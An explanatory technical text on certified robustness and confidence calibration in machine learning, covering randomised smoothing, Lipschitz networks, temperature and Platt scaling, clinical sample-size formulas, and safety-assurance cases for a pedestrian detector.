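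Randomised smoothing can certify almost any existing classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. In a two-class task, if the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the winning answer gets a share p of the votes, no perturbation with Euclidean length below σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian cumulative distribution. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, this distance is 0.32. The guarantee holds only with a stated probability, because p is estimated from a finite number of votes. Each answer also requires many runs of the model. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) lists smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading approaches for Euclidean perturbations.

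### One limit for both failures

In Chiron and colleagues' networks, certificates were useful only when the Lipschitz limit was strict. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 0.14 was 62.1% with a limit of 4 and 0.8% with a limit of 128. Yet the network with the limit of 128 withstood real attacks of up to 0.5 on 32.8% of images. Low certified accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a network is brittle, because the network's slope near most images may be far below the limit.

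Chiron and colleagues also developed LiST, which uses calibration to choose the Lipschitz limit. After each epoch, it finds the temperature that best corrects the network's confidence on held-out images, then divides the limit by that temperature. If the network is over-confident and needs a temperature of 1.25, a limit of 40 becomes 32. Training continues until the limit settles.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Calibration error |
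|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0% | 0.3% | 4.7% |
| LiST | 86.6% | 43.3% | 0.8% |
| LiST, with a loss that rewards wider gaps | 76.9% | 53.0% | 1.2% |

This is good evidence that one form of capacity control can repair much of both failures at once, but it lowers ordinary accuracy by 6 to 16 points.

The limit that LiST settled on also fell as the sample shrank, from about 35 with 50,000 training images to 16 with 10,000 and 5 with 1,000. Chiron and colleagues attribute this to an easier task, but the capacity view also predicts it, since a smaller sample should need a more restricted class to keep confidence reliable.

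### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate guarantees that an answer is stable, but the answer may be wrong. A network that misses a pedestrian may be certified to miss that pedestrian under every small perturbation. The guarantee covers only the chosen perturbation set, so a certificate for small Euclidean changes doesn't cover a sign that is rotated or has a sticker on it.

Errors in software can also invalidate the guarantee. The usual procedure for estimating a layer's largest singular value approaches the true value from below, so stopping too soon makes the guaranteed distance too large. If the estimate is 5% too low in each of 20 layers, the network's true Lipschitz constant can be 2.8 times the assumed one. *Lipschitz Thinking* cites a formal analysis that found exploitable flaws in one widely known certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier certified 98.42% of MNIST test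 images as robust at a distance where attacks succeeded.

The method doesn't yet work well for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Their attention layers multiply the input by functions of itself, so the slope of these layers has no upper limit. Researchers have built modified attention layers with a limited slope, but none has achieved certified distances comparable to those of convolutional networks.

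### Recalibration as learning in a very small class

Recalibration is a second learning problem. The designer keeps the trained network fixed and uses held-out examples to choose, from a small class of functions, a correction to apply to its scores.

Temperature scaling divides every score by one adjustable number, the temperature T. Suppose a two-class model gives 100 held-out answers at 0.95 confidence, and 80 are right. A confidence of 0.95 corresponds to a score of 2.94 and one of 0.80 to a score of 1.39, so the best temperature is 2.94 / 1.39, or about 2.1. Platt scaling has two adjustable numbers, a and b, and replaces each score s with a·s + b, so it can shift the scores as well as stretch or shrink them. Isotonic regression can map the model's original confidence to a corrected one using any curve that never falls as the original confidence rises.

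The more flexible methods can correct more kinds of error, but they also overfit more easily. Suppose a designer sorts five held-out examples by the model's probability of "yes", and their labels are no, yes, no, yes, yes. Isotonic regression averages neighbouring labels that are out of order, which gives corrected probabilities of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. It gives the last two a probability of 1 because both happened to be "yes", which makes the model over-confident again.

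Temperature and Platt scaling fit a fixed number of parameters, so the average squared error of the fitted curve usually falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of held-out examples. Isotonic regression fits a monotone curve, and its error falls more slowly, in proportion to n^(−2/3). Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes about 10 times as many examples for temperature or Platt scaling and about 32 times as many for isotonic regression. However, temperature and Platt scaling can only approach the best curve in their class. If the true correction has a different shape, isotonic regression will do better once there are enough examples.

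Berta and colleagues proved that temperature scaling can perfectly calibrate a linear classifier when the inputs of two equally common classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread, centred at opposite points. If one class is more common, the correction also needs an offset, as in Platt scaling.

Temperature scaling does not reduce accuracy, but Platt scaling can change some answers because its offset moves the decision boundary. Isotonic regression can give different inputs the same confidence, losing information about which answer is more likely to be right.

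### Recalibration when conditions change

None of these corrections carries over reliably to new conditions. In the earlier example, a soft mango is good with probability 0.8 in summer and 0.5 in winter, and a firm mango with probability 0.2 in summer and 0.06 in winter. A model corrected on summer data by any of the three methods would, in winter, overestimate the probability that a mango is good.

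With labelled winter mangoes, Platt scaling could repair this exactly. The right scores are 1.39 and −1.39 in summer and 0 and −2.77 in winter, so adding an offset of −1.39 corrects both. Temperature scaling could not, because it divides both scores by the same number, which cannot turn 1.39 and −1.39 into 0 and −2.77.

Some other changes can't be corrected by any of the three methods. Suppose a detector reports 0.9 confidence on both clear and foggy images, but is right about 90% of the clear ones and 50% of the foggy ones. Any correction that uses only the confidence must give both groups the same value. If it were fitted to an equal mixture of the two, it would report 0.7, which matches the average accuracy but is too low for clear images and too high for foggy ones.

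Varshney (2016) warns in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* that distance from the decision boundary is a poor guide to confidence where training examples are sparse, because the model's built-in assumptions may determine where the boundary lies. Varshney recommends that a person always examine inputs with rare combinations of features, even when the model's confidence is high.

### Planning sample size in clinical prediction

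Medical statisticians use the link between parameters, sample size and over-confidence to plan studies. A clinical prediction model estimates a patient's risk of an outcome such as a heart attack, usually by logistic regression. To check it, researchers fit another logistic regression to new patients, with the original model's score as the only input. The coefficient of that score is the calibration slope, the same quantity as the multiplier a in Platt scaling.

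A slope of 1 means the predictions are spread out by the right amount, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. With a slope of 0.8 and no offset, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have an actual risk of about 85%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have one of about 15%. The slope doesn't detect every fault, since it can equal 1 even when every score is too high by the same amount.

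Riley, Snell and colleagues (2018), in *Sample size formulae for developing a multivariable prediction model based on expected shrinkage*, set out to replace rules of thumb with a calculation based on the expected over-confidence. The calculation starts with the likelihood-ratio statistic, LR, which measures how much better a model fits its sample than one that gives everybody the same risk. Even a useless parameter raises LR by about 1 on average, because it fits some noise. With p parameters, about p of the total is therefore spurious, and the expected calibration slope is roughly

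S = 1 − p/LR

The Cox-Snell R² expresses the same improvement on a scale that doesn't grow with the number of patients, n. It is defined so that LR = −n ln(1 − R²). The R² measured on the sample is too high, and its expected value is about R²/S, where R² now stands for the value on new patients. Substituting this into the formula for S and solving for n gives the criterion:

n = p / ((S − 1) ln(1 − R²/S))

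Researchers usually aim for S = 0.9. If they expect an R² of 0.1, then ln(1 − 0.1/0.9) is −0.118, so a model with 20 parameters needs about 1,700 patients and one with 200 needs about 17,000. The required number of patients is proportional to the number of parameters, just as over-confidence depended on d/n in Bai and colleagues' theorem. Stronger predictors reduce the number needed, because noise then makes up a smaller part of the fit.

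The formula reproduces the sample sizes in later studies. *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations* gives minimum samples of 898 and 749 patients for ten predictors, which the formula yields at R² values of about 0.095 and 0.113. The criterion controls only the average slope, so an individual study of the recommended size can still produce an over-confident model.

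An older rule requires ten events per parameter, where an event is a patient who has the outcome. If 20% of patients have it, a model with 20 parameters would need 1,000 patients under this rule, but with an R² of 0.1 its expected slope would be only about 0.84. The rule can also be too strict. The systematic review *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* gives an example with 19 parameters and an R² of 0.356, for which the shrinkage criterion requires 378 patients. Two further criteria, for the optimism of R² and the precision of the average risk, raise the minimum to 488 patients, which still gives fewer than five events per parameter.

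Some researchers now use the criterion for machine-learning models. *Development and internal–external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a study of coronary artery disease, counted 32 parameters and expected an R² of 0.15, which gave a minimum sample size of 1,756. The study had 2,067 participants. But the 32 parameters were the coefficients a regression would need for the candidate predictors. A flexible model can combine the same predictors in many more ways, so it may still be over-confident with a sample of this size.

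If every weight counts as a parameter, the criterion would require over 900 million patients for a network with 11 million weights and an R² of 0.1, although some networks of that size are well calibrated with far smaller samples. The derivation assumes an unpenalised regression in which each parameter fits its own share of noise, and neither count gives the equivalent number for a network. For flexible models, the criterion is therefore best used as a rough minimum, followed by measuring the calibration slope on new patients.

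### Evidence for a safety argument

Safety engineers have to show which remedy addresses which failure, and how they know it works. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) does this in a table for a pedestrian detector. Four of its entries follow, slightly simplified.

| Failure | Cause | Design measure and metric | Runtime measure and metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable confidence | Uncalibrated output probabilities | Temperature scaling; remaining error and accuracy rates | None |
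| Lack of robustness | Sensitivity to minor changes in the input | Adversarial training; robustness to attacks and perturbations | Robustness certificates; certifiable perturbation strength |
| Missed pedestrians in some conditions | Incomplete specification and oversight | Balanced training set; coverage of operating conditions | Comparison with other sensors; share of errors caught |
| False alarms in new conditions | Shift in the distribution of inputs | None | Detection of unfamiliar inputs; share of errors caught |

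The remaining error rate is the share of all answers that are wrong but above a confidence threshold, and the remaining accuracy rate is the share that are right and above it. If 20 of a detector's 1,000 answers are wrong and above the threshold, and 700 are right and above it, the rates are 2% and 70%. These rates measure how often the system would accept a wrong answer under the test conditions, but they don't cover fog if the test had none. They also don't measure whether the stated probabilities are correct. In a two-class model, temperature scaling keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it changes the rates only in ways that moving the threshold could.

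Accuracy under attack measures only how well a model resists the attacks tried so far, and a stronger one may succeed. A certificate guarantees that no attack within a given distance of the input can change the model's prediction. A car could treat a small guaranteed distance like low confidence and slow down. But this would not catch a missed pedestrian if the wrong prediction had a large guaranteed distance.

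A training set can cover every listed condition and still contain wrong labels or fragile features, and nobody can count the conditions missing from the list. The share of errors caught depends on which errors the engineers tested. If a camera misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and radar catches 90% of those misses, the combined system misses one in 10,000. If heavy rain affects both sensors, the system may miss far more pedestrians in that weather.

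Burton combines such evidence with direct measurement of the system's failure rate, runtime safeguards, and changes to the design when the other evidence is too weak. To show by direct measurement alone, with 95% confidence, that a system fails on fewer than one input in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 independent tests without a failure. The result applies only to inputs like those in the tests, and Burton points out that nobody can fully describe the distribution of inputs in an open environment such as a road.

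Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe AMLAS, a six-stage process for building the whole safety argument. The first two stages define the component's role and its safety requirements. The next three cover the data, the training and the verification of the model on new inputs, and the last covers its use in the complete system. If verification shows that a road-sign detector fails under certain conditions, the engineers may revise the robustness requirement and collect more data. They must then train and verify the model again, because a certificate or a fitted temperature applies only to the network it was computed for.
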